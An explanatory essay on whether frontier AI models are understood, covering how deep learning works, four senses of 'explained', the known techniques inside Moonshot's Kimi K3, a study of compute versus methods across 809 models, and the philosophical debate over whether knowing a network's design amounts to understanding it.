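# Whether frontier AI models can be explained by known deep learning techniques

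## What a frontier model is made of, and four senses of "explained"

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer a chemistry question and translate a letter, whereas most older systems did one job. Developers produce these models by deep learning, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a very large mathematical function until its outputs fit a large set of examples. People write the adjusting procedure, but not the finished function. This has led to a dispute between people who agree on most of the facts. Some say that nobody understands frontier models, and others answer that engineers obviously do, because they built them.

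### The parts of a deep learning system

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides every deep learning system into an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The task is the objective, the score that training is meant to improve. These four parts, together with settings such as how much each training step adjusts the model, make up the recipe, which is everything a developer specifies to produce a model.

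The architecture is the layout of the function. In a neural network, it is a sequence of layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into a new list, mostly by multiplying and adding. The numbers a layer multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights, which determine what the network computes. Most frontier models use a variant of the transformer architecture.

For a language model, the data is text, which software first splits into tokens. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one, and each has an identifying number. The objective is to predict the next token. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss, a measure of error, is small when the token that came next had a high probability. The learning rule then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

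*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), implements all of this in 200 lines of Python. It trains on about 32,000 first names, and its tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for where a name begins and ends. The network's 4,192 weights start as random numbers, so its first predictions are about as good as picking at random among the 27 tokens, which corresponds to a loss of ln 27, or roughly 3.3. After a thousand adjustments to the weights, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss is near 2.37, equivalent to picking at random among about eleven tokens. The program then prints plausible invented names such as "kamon" and "karai".

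Attention is the part of a transformer that carries information from one token to another. The rest of each layer works on one token at a time. Suppose each token is a letter, and the network has processed "emm" and must predict the next one. For the latest letter, it computes a list of numbers called a query. For every letter so far, it has also computed two more lists, a key and a value. It multiplies the query against each key to get a match score, then converts the scores into shares that add up to one. It blends the values in those proportions, so the letters whose keys match best contribute most. In Karpathy's illustration, the "e" might count heavily because it is a vowel. This is only a possibility, because training sets the weights that produce the queries and keys, and nobody chooses by hand what they match.

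A frontier-scale model has the same basic structure. The model card of *Kimi K3*, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, lists 2.8 trillion weights, 93 layers and a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens. The model has about 670 million times as many weights as Karpathy's script. It uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, because it has 896 parallel blocks called experts and routes each token to 16 of them. Karpathy describes the differences between his script and a commercial model (better tokenisers, faster arithmetic, extra kinds of layer) and says that none of them changes the core algorithm.

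### How training proceeds

Developers train a frontier model in stages. The first and broadest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text over trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model will continue any document, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper.

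Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. Developers first continue training with the same objective on curated conversations. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The score can come from human raters, another model or, for mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer. Developers specify less in reinforcement learning than in the earlier stages. Pretraining data contains the right next token at every position, whereas a checking program may score only the final answer, and many different ways of working could earn the same score.

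Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In mid-2026 the largest training run it knew of was Grok 4's, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would take about sixteen years to do that many.

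### One learning step by hand

The learning rule is simple enough to work on paper. Let the model have a single weight *w*, and let it predict *w* times its input. The data is one example: for an input of 2, the right output is 6. The objective is the squared error, *L* = (2*w* − 6)². The learning rule is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{dL}{dw}$$

where the gradient *dL/dw* is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

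The weight *w* starts at 1. The model predicts 2, which misses the target by 4, so the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16, which is negative, so raising *w* would lower the loss. With η = 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, the prediction is 3.6, and the loss is 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. After ten steps, *w* is about 2.99 and still approaching 3.

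A person wrote "multiply the input by *w*", the example, the squared error and the update rule, but the 3 came from training. If the 6 in the data is changed to a 10, the same code ends up at 5. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in September 2026 that developers cannot design a full-sized model's specific behaviours as they would in ordinary software, and that "you're sort of growing it".

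With one weight, the outcome is easy to read, since a weight of 3 means "triple the input". In a large network, the rule treats every weight the same way, but each gradient depends on the current values of the other weights, so they all change together and no single weight has a meaning that anyone can read off. Simon and colleagues stress that a researcher can record every weight and gradient at every moment, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than hidden information. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* says that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation."

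### Four senses of "explained"

In 2023 the computer scientist Matt Welsh wrote that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work", and a critic in Communications of the ACM responded by asking what it would mean to understand one. The one-weight model can be understood in every reasonable sense. Its recipe is school calculus. Anyone can calculate in advance how fast the error will shrink, because the weight's distance from 3 is multiplied by 0.6 at each step. After ten steps, the starting distance of 2 has shrunk to 2 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.012. The procedure inside the trained model is "triple the input". For an input of 7, which never occurred in training, it will output something very close to 21.

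A frontier model can get a different answer to each of these questions, so they need separate names and tests.

1. Ingredients: does the recipe consist of published methods?
2. Aggregates: can someone calculate the model's average performance in advance?
3. Mechanism: can someone state the procedure that the trained network follows?
4. Behaviour: can someone foretell what the model will do in a new situation?

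The ingredients test is about whether a model is built from known methods, not whether its developer has disclosed them. Companies keep a lot secret, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* criticizes how little outsiders know about how the most advanced models are developed. But a secret recipe may contain a real invention or only familiar methods in unpublished proportions, so secrecy makes the test harder to apply but doesn't settle the result.

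Aggregates are averages over very many cases. A physicist cannot list the position of every atom in a gas and does not need to, because temperature and pressure describe most of what matters about the gas as a whole. Simon and colleagues want a theory that describes training through aggregates in the same way, which they call learning mechanics. Researchers already try to predict such quantities with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or training compute. A formula fitted to earlier models would pass this test as well as a derivation from the equations of training, but only the derivation would explain why the number has that value.

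In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) proposed a demanding standard for explaining a network's mechanism. The description should be good enough that a programmer could use it to write the network directly, without training. They had no such description for any powerful network, and neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how the trained networks worked. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, look for descriptions of this kind, usually of one small part at a time. Partial descriptions still have value because a mechanism can be explained to different degrees.

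The behaviour test rules out running the model to see what happens. It also has to allow for chance, because a language model outputs probabilities and software usually draws the next token from them at random. The most anyone could predict is how likely each response is. The writer SE Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that nobody can currently read the training code and work out what poem the model will write.

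Passing either the mechanism test or the behaviour test does not guarantee passing the other. A programmer can state exactly how their chess program picks a move and still lose to it, because they cannot carry out the procedure fast enough. Conversely, people can predict what their dogs will do at the sound of a lead without any theory of the canine brain.

### Unexplained, inexplicable and surprising

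The claim that nobody could explain something is much stronger than the claim that nobody has explained it so far, and it needs its own argument. Lillicrap and Kording offer one based on games. Three rules, taken in order of priority, make a player unbeatable at noughts and crosses. Nobody has found a similarly short list for Go, despite a long tradition of instructional books. They suspect that a broadly capable network is more like Go, because most of what it has absorbed is particular facts about a complicated world. For example, no principle would let anyone derive that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns tend to hold them.

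Lillicrap and Kording's evidence was that engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. This is suggestive, but it shows only what had failed by 2019. It also treats compressing a network and explaining it as the same problem, when one could be possible without the other. A telephone directory does not compress into a few rules, yet "find the name alphabetically and read across" is a good account of how to use one. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that someone may find a compact description or prove that none exists.

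Roman Yampolskiy, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), expects models to become less comprehensible to people as they become more powerful. Gyges gives a possible reason. If a system were so well optimised that nothing in it was wasted, the only correct explanation of what it did would be as large as the system itself. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and whether real networks come anywhere near it has to be measured.

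Whether a result is surprising is also separate from whether it can be explained. If we raise the one-weight model's learning rate from 0.05 to 0.3, the weight jumps from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.92. This would surprise someone who expected larger steps to speed up learning, but one line of algebra explains it. Each step multiplies the weight's distance from 3 by 1 − 0.3 × 8 = −1.4, so the weight overshoots further every time. A surprising result from a frontier model is therefore weak evidence that no explanation exists. Nor is it evidence that anyone has an explanation when a model behaves as expected, since a medicine can do exactly what doctors expect for decades while nobody knows how it acts in the body.

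### Two statements that sound contradictory

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject such claims, arguing that scientists know the structure of these networks "because we designed and built them".

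Amodei is talking about mechanism, and to some extent about behaviour. He complains that nobody can say precisely why a model chooses certain words over others or why it sometimes makes a mistake. In a footnote he lists what developers do control: the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. Guest and colleagues mean the structure that engineers specified, which belongs under ingredients. They accept that computational systems of every sort, including pendulums, behave in ways people cannot predict. The two statements are therefore compatible. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* attacks the industry's habit of pleading ignorance, but it concedes that Amodei "is speaking accurately" about the inner workings.

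Guest and colleagues still disagree with Amodei about what counts as understanding. They hold that knowing a model's structure and task is understanding it, and that denying this is mystification that helps to sell a product. Amodei thinks safety depends on the part that this knowledge leaves out.

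## Whether the methods behind frontier models are new

The ingredients test is whether a model's recipe consists of known methods, and "known" can mean several things. In the strict sense, a method is known only if somebody had already published it in exactly the form the developer used, and at the same size. Very little at the frontier would pass, because developers keep building larger models than anyone has described before. If a method only has to resemble something published, nearly everything passes, including the transformer, which resembled earlier networks that used attention but was still an invention when Google researchers published it in 2017.

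A reading between these two is more useful. A technique is known, for a given model, if somebody published it before the model came out and showed that it worked in a smaller model. A known technique is adapted if the developer changed it in a way nobody had published. A technique is an invention if nothing published does the same job in a similar way.

The best-documented models near the frontier are Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, and its successor K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November. In its technical report, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot ranked K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of every other model it tested.

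### The parts of Kimi K3

K3 belongs to a line of open Chinese models that grew larger while keeping much of the same design. Moonshot's report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes K2, K3's predecessor, as similar in architecture to DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in December 2024.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
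| Layers | 61 | 61 | 93 |
| Experts | 256 | 384 | 896 |
| Experts used per token | 8 | 8 | 16 |

All three are mixtures of experts, the usual name for models that route tokens in this way. Moonshot gave K2 more experts than DeepSeek-V3 because experiments on small models showed that adding experts reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss. A model that used one expert in 48 reached a loss of 1.5 with 1.69 times less compute than a model that used one in eight.

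K3 adds a compression step that NVIDIA had already published. With so many experts, moving numbers between chips becomes a bottleneck. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes shortening each token's list of numbers before sending it to the experts, which frees capacity for more experts. In NVIDIA's comparison, the list went from 4,096 numbers to 1,024, and the number of experts rose from 128 to 512. *LatentMoE* (2026) reports tests on models of up to 95 billion weights. K3, which is 29 times as large, halves the list from 7,168 numbers to 3,584.

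Moonshot also had to spread work evenly across 896 experts. DeepSeek-V3 did this by nudging each expert's priority up or down by a fixed step. K3 calculates the adjustment directly from the distribution of scores that tokens give each expert. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot gives a proof that this can in theory reach perfect balance. K3's method is an adaptation, and is probably the part of the model closest to an invention.

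Kimi Delta Attention has a longer history. Ordinary attention compares the latest token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Kimi Delta Attention keeps a table of fixed size. For each new token, the model fades the table's contents, writes in the token's value and reads out whatever matches the token's query, so the work grows in proportion to the text's length. Because a fixed table cannot hold everything, K3 uses this method in 69 layers and keeps a form of full attention, taken from DeepSeek-V2, in the other 24.

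Zhang and colleagues (2025) published the combination in *Kimi Linear* about nine months before K3. Their attention method extended Gated DeltaNet, an older design, with finer control over how the table fades. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a production version of their model, scaled up from 48 billion weights. Moonshot changed one detail by limiting the fading at each step. Without a limit, the fading in the earlier model could push intermediate values beyond what the chip's fast number format can hold, so part of the calculation had to take a slower route. According to third-party study notes on *Kimi K3*, the limit made the slower route unnecessary by changing only the range of one quantity, and the algorithm stayed the same.

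Attention residuals concern how layers pass information to each other. In the usual design, the input to a layer is the plain sum of everything before it: the token's own list of numbers, *v*₀, and the outputs of earlier layers, *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. Attention residuals give each of these a weight, as Raschka's explainer *Attention Residuals* sets out:

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i$$

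The shares α differ from token to token and add up to one, so layer 90 can draw mainly on layer 3 if that helps. Chen and colleagues published the method in *Attention Residuals* in March 2026. They trained a 48-billion-weight model on 1.4 trillion tokens and found improvements on every task they evaluated. K3 uses a version that groups the layers into blocks, which takes fewer computing resources. In November, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) described the same technique in another developer's model.

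### When a known method breaks at a larger size

The optimiser is the full version of the learning rule. The simple rule moves each weight by its own gradient. Muon, the optimiser used to train K2 and K3, instead updates a whole grid of weights together and evens out the update so that a few strong directions do not dominate it. In an earlier project called Moonlight, Moonshot found that Muon clearly beat the standard optimiser, AdamW, at equal compute.

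When Moonshot then trained a model of 53 billion weights, the match scores between queries and keys quickly passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. One existing fix let the underlying numbers grow too far before it acted, and another did not work with K2's type of attention. Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each attention unit after every step and, if it exceeds 100, shrinks the weights that produce that unit's queries and keys. Moonshot then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in its loss. The largest scores stayed at the cap of 100 early on, then fell to a stable range after about 30% of the training steps. For K3, Moonshot adapted Muon again, so that it updates each attention unit separately.

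A technique's earlier use at smaller scale therefore does not guarantee that it will work in a frontier model. An engineer who had read everything published about Muon in early 2025 would still not have known how to make it work for K2.

Reinforcement learning has a similar history at Moonshot. Moonshot AI describes its report on Kimi K1.5, an earlier reasoning model, as being about scaling reinforcement learning, and K2's training combined automatic checks of answers with the model's grading of its own work. For K3, Moonshot trained nine specialist versions, covering general, agentic and coding work at three levels of effort, and then trained one model to imitate all nine. According to genaiassembling, training and evaluation together used 51.2 million sandboxes, small virtual machines where a model can run programs safely.

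K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training across hundreds of domains at once, with substantially more compute. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. The main change to attention was also borrowed. Raschka notes that the 24 full-attention layers now use DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which a trained component selects up to 2,048 earlier positions to attend to.

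K3 and K3.1 Pro thus consist of known techniques and adaptations of them, with no clear invention. Outsiders can check much of this. One programmer used the published report to implement *Kimi K3* from scratch. The implementation has 2.778 trillion weights, compared with Moonshot's figure of 2.78 trillion, and the same code can run a 20-million-weight version on a laptop. The project does not include full-scale training.

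### Where the 2.5-fold gain comes from

Moonshot puts K3's "overall scaling efficiency" at about 2.5 times K2's, which means K3's methods need roughly 40% as much compute for the same improvement. The figure covers the architecture, training recipe and data recipe together, so we can't tell from it how much attention residuals or the extra experts contributed. The model's size grew by a larger factor. K3 uses 3.2 times as many weights per token as K2, so it does roughly 3.2 times as much arithmetic per token.

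The data recipe is the hardest part to check. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* listed the training datasets among the things Moonshot had not disclosed at launch. An experiment in the K2 report shows how much data preparation can matter. Moonshot continued training an early version of K2 on encyclopedia text, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after ten passes over the original text and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewordings written by a language model. Rewording text is not a scientific breakthrough, but the architecture was the same in both cases, so a rival who copied only the architecture would miss the gain.

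### Compute and technique across 809 models

A single company's figure for a single model says little about the field. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. Their equation is

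$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *yᵢ* is the model's score as a fraction, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 90% has about 2.2. Log-odds are convenient because they can keep rising as the score approaches its limit of 100%. Training compute, *cᵢ*, is estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. δₜ is the gain shared by all developers by a given period, νⱼ is one developer's gain beyond that, and εᵢ is the part of the individual model's result that the other terms don't explain.

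The fitted value of β_c is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, δ rose by 0.69. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 gives 0.88, and 10 to the power of 0.88 is about 7.5. Shared progress in methods therefore had the same effect as using about 7.5 times the compute.

Such a gain raises a model's score from 50% to about 67%, because adding 0.69 to log-odds of 0 gives odds of e^0.69, or about 2 to 1. If the same conversion held for K3's 2.5-fold gain, it would raise a score of 50% to about 58%.

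Mertens and colleagues express the other terms as multiples of compute in the same way. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 61 times, the high end of the range. Efficiency also varies within companies. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, even after the regression controls for company and date.

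These factors are large, but compute grew by more. The best model of the first period was Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best of the last was GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times as much compute by the study's estimates. Of the 2.5 improvement in log-odds, extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the companies 0.3, while the model term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. On this accounting, compute explains 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, and the study's summary figure for the frontier is 80 to 90%.

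Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Both figures can be right because compute can explain most of the gap between models trained with very different amounts of it, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, but little of the variation among models with similar amounts. Many of the 809 models have exactly the same amount. The study matched 770 of them to 211 base models. Most of those that are not base models themselves are fine-tuned versions, which are copies trained further for a particular purpose, and the study assigns them the training data of their base model. Compute therefore cannot explain differences in score between copies of the same base model.

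The model term ε accounts for 47% of the variation. This term covers everything the equation leaves out, such as data quality, fine-tuning, specialisation and luck, so the 47% can't all be attributed to technique.

### How far to trust the 80 to 90%

The estimate for GPT-4.5 is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the model's size or the amount of training data. Mertens and colleagues used estimates from a website, as they did for 16 models in all. Their figure is about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than that run, it used at most about 630 times as much as Llama 2, and the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.2.

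The estimated effect of extra compute also depends on which models go into the regression. For the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, a 630-fold increase accounts for about 1.3 of the 2.5 improvement. This is rough, because a different compute figure for GPT-4.5 would also change the fitted rate, but it suggests that compute could explain closer to half of the improvement than all of it. Mertens and colleagues still found compute dominant when they repeated their analysis without the 16 estimated models. This is weaker evidence than it might be, because the models they removed include the closed ones at the frontier.

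The factor of 7.5 for shared progress is also fragile. It falls to about 2 when the sample includes only major developers, and the underlying coefficient is then no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. In the full sample, the whole gain appears by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and the last period adds nothing. So 7.5 is not a safe basis for a yearly rate of progress, and it would be a mistake to extend it to 2026.

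Another weakness is that the analysis relies on a single main benchmark. As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeated it on a set of hard mathematics problems. Compute's share at the frontier was somewhat lower, at 73 to 75%. Shared progress was 11-fold, and the spread between models was 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had deliberately trained for mathematics.

The data also end before most of the growth in reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. With those models included, frontier progress depended less on training compute, although compute remained the largest factor. If the equation were applied today, K3.1 Pro would get the same compute figure as K3, because the two share a base model. The gain from the extra reinforcement learning would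 then look like better technique, even though Moonshot says it used more compute.

The regression can also understate the contribution of methods, because a company can only use as much compute as its methods allow. When K2's designers fixed Muon, they made it possible to train a trillion-weight model efficiently, but a regression would attribute most of the benefit to compute. The 80 to 90% therefore means that developers' better methods mostly didn't raise scores for the same compute. It doesn't mean that anyone with enough chips and a 2022 textbook could have built GPT-4.5.

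### Secret methods and borrowed abilities

Outsiders can't trace the parts of Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's best models as they can with K3. The MIT study includes too few closed models to fill this gap. It estimates that OpenAI gets about ten times as much out of compute as a small developer, but the margin of error runs from roughly a fifth as much to more than 500 times as much. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as imprecise. The study measures what it calls "secret sauce" well for companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA, which have released many small models, but hardly at all for the laboratories people usually associate with the term.

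K3 offers better evidence, though it is indirect. If the leading laboratories depended on a secret invention, a developer without it should be far behind. In July 2026, K3's model card gave it 81.2% on FrontierSWE, a test of long software tasks, against 86.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 71.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was further behind the leader on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, where it scored 23.4%, Fable 5 28.6% and Sol 32.3%. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a demanding test of command-line work, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot reported all these comparisons. They make it unlikely that most of what the closed models of 2026 could do required an unpublished kind of method. They don't rule out such a method, especially in models the laboratories haven't released.

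Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, complicates this argument. The second model can gain abilities without repeating the work that produced them. If an open developer trained on text from a closed model, its own model might match the closed one without using the same methods, and the small gap between them would be weak evidence for the argument. Moonshot built K3's nine specialist teachers itself, so this concern doesn't apply to that stage of training. But the rest of the data may include text written by other models, and public documents don't show how much K3's abilities depend on it.

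The same problem affects the MIT study, which counts the use of teacher models as part of a company's technique. To show how efficient small models have become, Mertens and colleagues compare two that score a little above 15%. Google's Flan UL2 took about 10²³·¹ operations, and NVIDIA's Minitron 4B took 10²¹·⁴, about 50 times fewer. But NVIDIA made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and training what was left to imitate the original. By the study's formula, 10²¹·⁴ operations would train a model with four billion weights on only about 100 billion tokens. That covers the retraining but not the computation used to train the original model. Some of the saving is real, since a developer who already has the large model can make the small one with little computation, but the comparison doesn't show a 50-fold improvement in training from scratch.

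### What familiar ingredients leave open

Frontier models probably come from known techniques, steadily adapted and run at much greater scale. The evidence for this is strong for K3 and circumstantial for the closed models.

Even if the leading laboratories published their full recipes and every part had a predecessor, we would still not know why using a smaller fraction of a larger pool of experts lowers the loss. Moonshot measured that effect and fitted a curve to it, but did not derive it from anything more basic. We also could not predict from the recipes what a given run would produce. Each company knows every ingredient of its own models, yet those models differ 41-fold in compute efficiency. Moonshot's engineers had written down every step of the procedure that sent the attention scores past 1,000, but they learned of the problem only when they saw it happen.

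## Whether knowing how a network is built amounts to understanding it

An engineer with the full recipe for a model already knows a great deal about it, and Guest and colleagues argue that this knowledge amounts to understanding. They argue against mysterianism, the view in the philosophy of mind that people cannot understand human thought, and consider it a blunder to apply that view to machines that people made. They call the claim that nobody knows how neural networks work "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst".

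Guest and colleagues argue from four premises. Engineers know a network's structure because they designed it. They know what the network is for and which outputs it should give for the training inputs. They understand a single unit, the small calculation that a network repeats many times. Finally, nobody can predict everything a network will do, but this is true of all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, and experts understand those perfectly well. To explain why so many people still find networks mysterious, Guest and colleagues say that "understanding" has no technical meaning in such claims, and that the talk of mystery serves to sell AI.

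Hardly anyone denies that engineers know a network's structure and its task. People disagree about what follows from understanding one unit, and from other systems being unpredictable too.

### From one unit to three

A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a curve that squeezes it between 0 and 1. With two inputs, the calculation is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)}}$$

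where *b* is a constant that training also adjusts. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating, say, the chance of a disease from age and blood pressure. Many modern networks use a different curve, but the calculation is just as simple. Guest and colleagues ask why understanding one such unit should not carry over to thousands of them.

Three connected units can output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise, but a single unit cannot. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, is above zero, and 0 if not. A single unit would have to output 0 when both inputs are 0, so *b* cannot be positive. It would also have to output 1 when only one input is 1, so *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* must both be positive. Their total, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, is then positive too. Because *b* is zero or negative,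 *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is at least as large as that total, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

Three units can do the task in more than one way. In network A, one unit checks whether the inputs add up to more than 0.5, another checks whether they add up to more than 1.5, and the output unit gives 1 if only the first is true. In network B, one unit checks whether *x*₁ is more than 0.5 above *x*₂, another checks whether *x*₂ is more than 0.5 above *x*₁, and the output unit gives 1 if either is true. The two networks give the same output for every pair of 0s and 1s, but for the inputs 2 and 0, A gives 0 and B gives 1.

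Networks A and B have the same layout, the same kind of unit and the same task. Someone who knows only these things cannot tell which procedure a trained network follows, or what it will do with an input outside its training data, because both depend on the weights. Guest and colleagues could fairly reply that the weights aren't hidden either. Each network has nine weights, counting the constants, and a patient reader can work out the procedure from them in a few minutes, but nobody can do that with the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.

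### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level is the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows and how it represents information. The implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. In Marr's terms, networks A and B do the same task with the same kind of parts but differ at the algorithmic level.

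In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly applies the scheme to language models. The task is clear, since training rewards correct predictions of the next token. The implementation, matrix multiplications on parallel hardware, is also well understood, but the algorithmic level is still poorly described. Kelly compares calling a language model a pattern matcher to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river branches as it does.

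On this view, the gap comes from how people make networks. Programmers write the procedure that an ordinary program follows, whereas network developers choose an objective that many procedures could satisfy. Kelly also thinks that a list of a network's parts would not be enough, just as a list of an engine's parts is not a theory of the engine. He follows the example of the engineer Sadi Carnot, who worked out what any theory of heat engines would have to explain before the physics needed for one existed.

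### A chess engine, a database, a pendulum and a gas

Suppose you are playing against an ordinary chess program. You know the rules and may inspect the computer, but you don't know how far ahead the program looks. If it searches every line three half-moves deep, it will find any checkmate it can force in two moves, since that takes its first move, your reply and its second move. It can easily miss a mate in three, which takes five half-moves. Knowing the search depth would help you set a trap just beyond it.

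Search depth is part of how the program works, and you can know the task and the hardware without knowing the depth, which supports Kelly. But this is an ordinary gap in knowledge, which you could fill by asking the programmer or by giving the program longer and longer puzzles to see where it starts to fail. It would be silly to call the program a mystery, and here Guest and colleagues have a point. With a trained network, there is no programmer to ask, because nobody chose a depth and the network may not search ahead at all, but you could still test it with the puzzles.

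The owner of a database can understand it without having read its records, because people designed its method of storing and finding them and described that method in a manual. Even if a network merely stored data, as Guest and colleagues hold, its storage method would have come from training. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* treats training as a process that keeps information relevant to the objective and discards the rest. It also found that different open models compress differently, probably because of their data and training recipes. Someone who thinks of a network as a database therefore still has to find out how that particular database works.

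The pendulum is a better example for Guest and colleagues. A double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, obeys equations that fit on a page, yet its motion soon becomes impossible to forecast. If errors grow tenfold every second, a forecast based on a starting angle measured to a thousandth of a degree will be off by a whole degree after three seconds. Measuring the angle a thousand times more precisely would delay that error by only three more seconds. A physicist can explain all this beforehand, and so can understand the motion without being able to predict it.

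This shows that being unable to predict networks does not by itself mean we do not understand them. But for most of what a large network does, the engineer has no explanation shorter than the full calculation, whereas the physicist can explain briefly why the pendulum moves as it does. This is a bigger problem for networks than small measurement errors, since an engineer can copy every weight exactly and run the model again.

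A gas is a difficult case for the single-unit argument because understanding individual molecules was not enough to explain how the gas behaves. Physicists knew Newton's laws, which describe how one molecule moves and bounces, long before they could explain why heat flows from a hot body to a cold one. Statistical mechanics, the theory that connects the motion of molecules to heat and pressure, advanced their understanding without adding a new kind of molecule.

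The comparison with a gas is limited, however. Averages describe a gas well because swapping two similar molecules makes no difference to it, whereas swapping weights at random would stop a network from working. A theory modelled on statistical mechanics might therefore predict how quickly a network's error falls during training without revealing what procedure the trained network follows.

### How far each side can press its case

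Guest and colleagues could object that the demand for an algorithmic account is too strict. A modern operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, and no one person knows the procedure in all of them, so by that standard nobody would understand any large piece of software. This is a good objection to demanding a complete account, but a large network differs from an operating system because most of what happens inside it had no author who knew what it was supposed to do. Each part of an operating system did have such an author, and other engineers can usually recover the purpose from the code.

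They could also object to how much the other side infers from theorems. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. A transformer that writes intermediate results and reads them back can in principle carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. These results don't show which algorithms a frontier model learns in training. Perhaps training finds only a small set of rather dull procedures. In that case the algorithmic level would hold few surprises, and Guest and colleagues would be nearly right about it.

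Anyone who defends the algorithmic level has to concede this, but it doesn't follow that knowing how a network is built amounts to understanding it. Nobody has proved that training finds only trivial procedures, and knowing the training method doesn't settle the question. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out, and they have already identified some circuits that do more than look up stored answers. Building a network therefore doesn't tell engineers how it works, including whether it searches or memorises.

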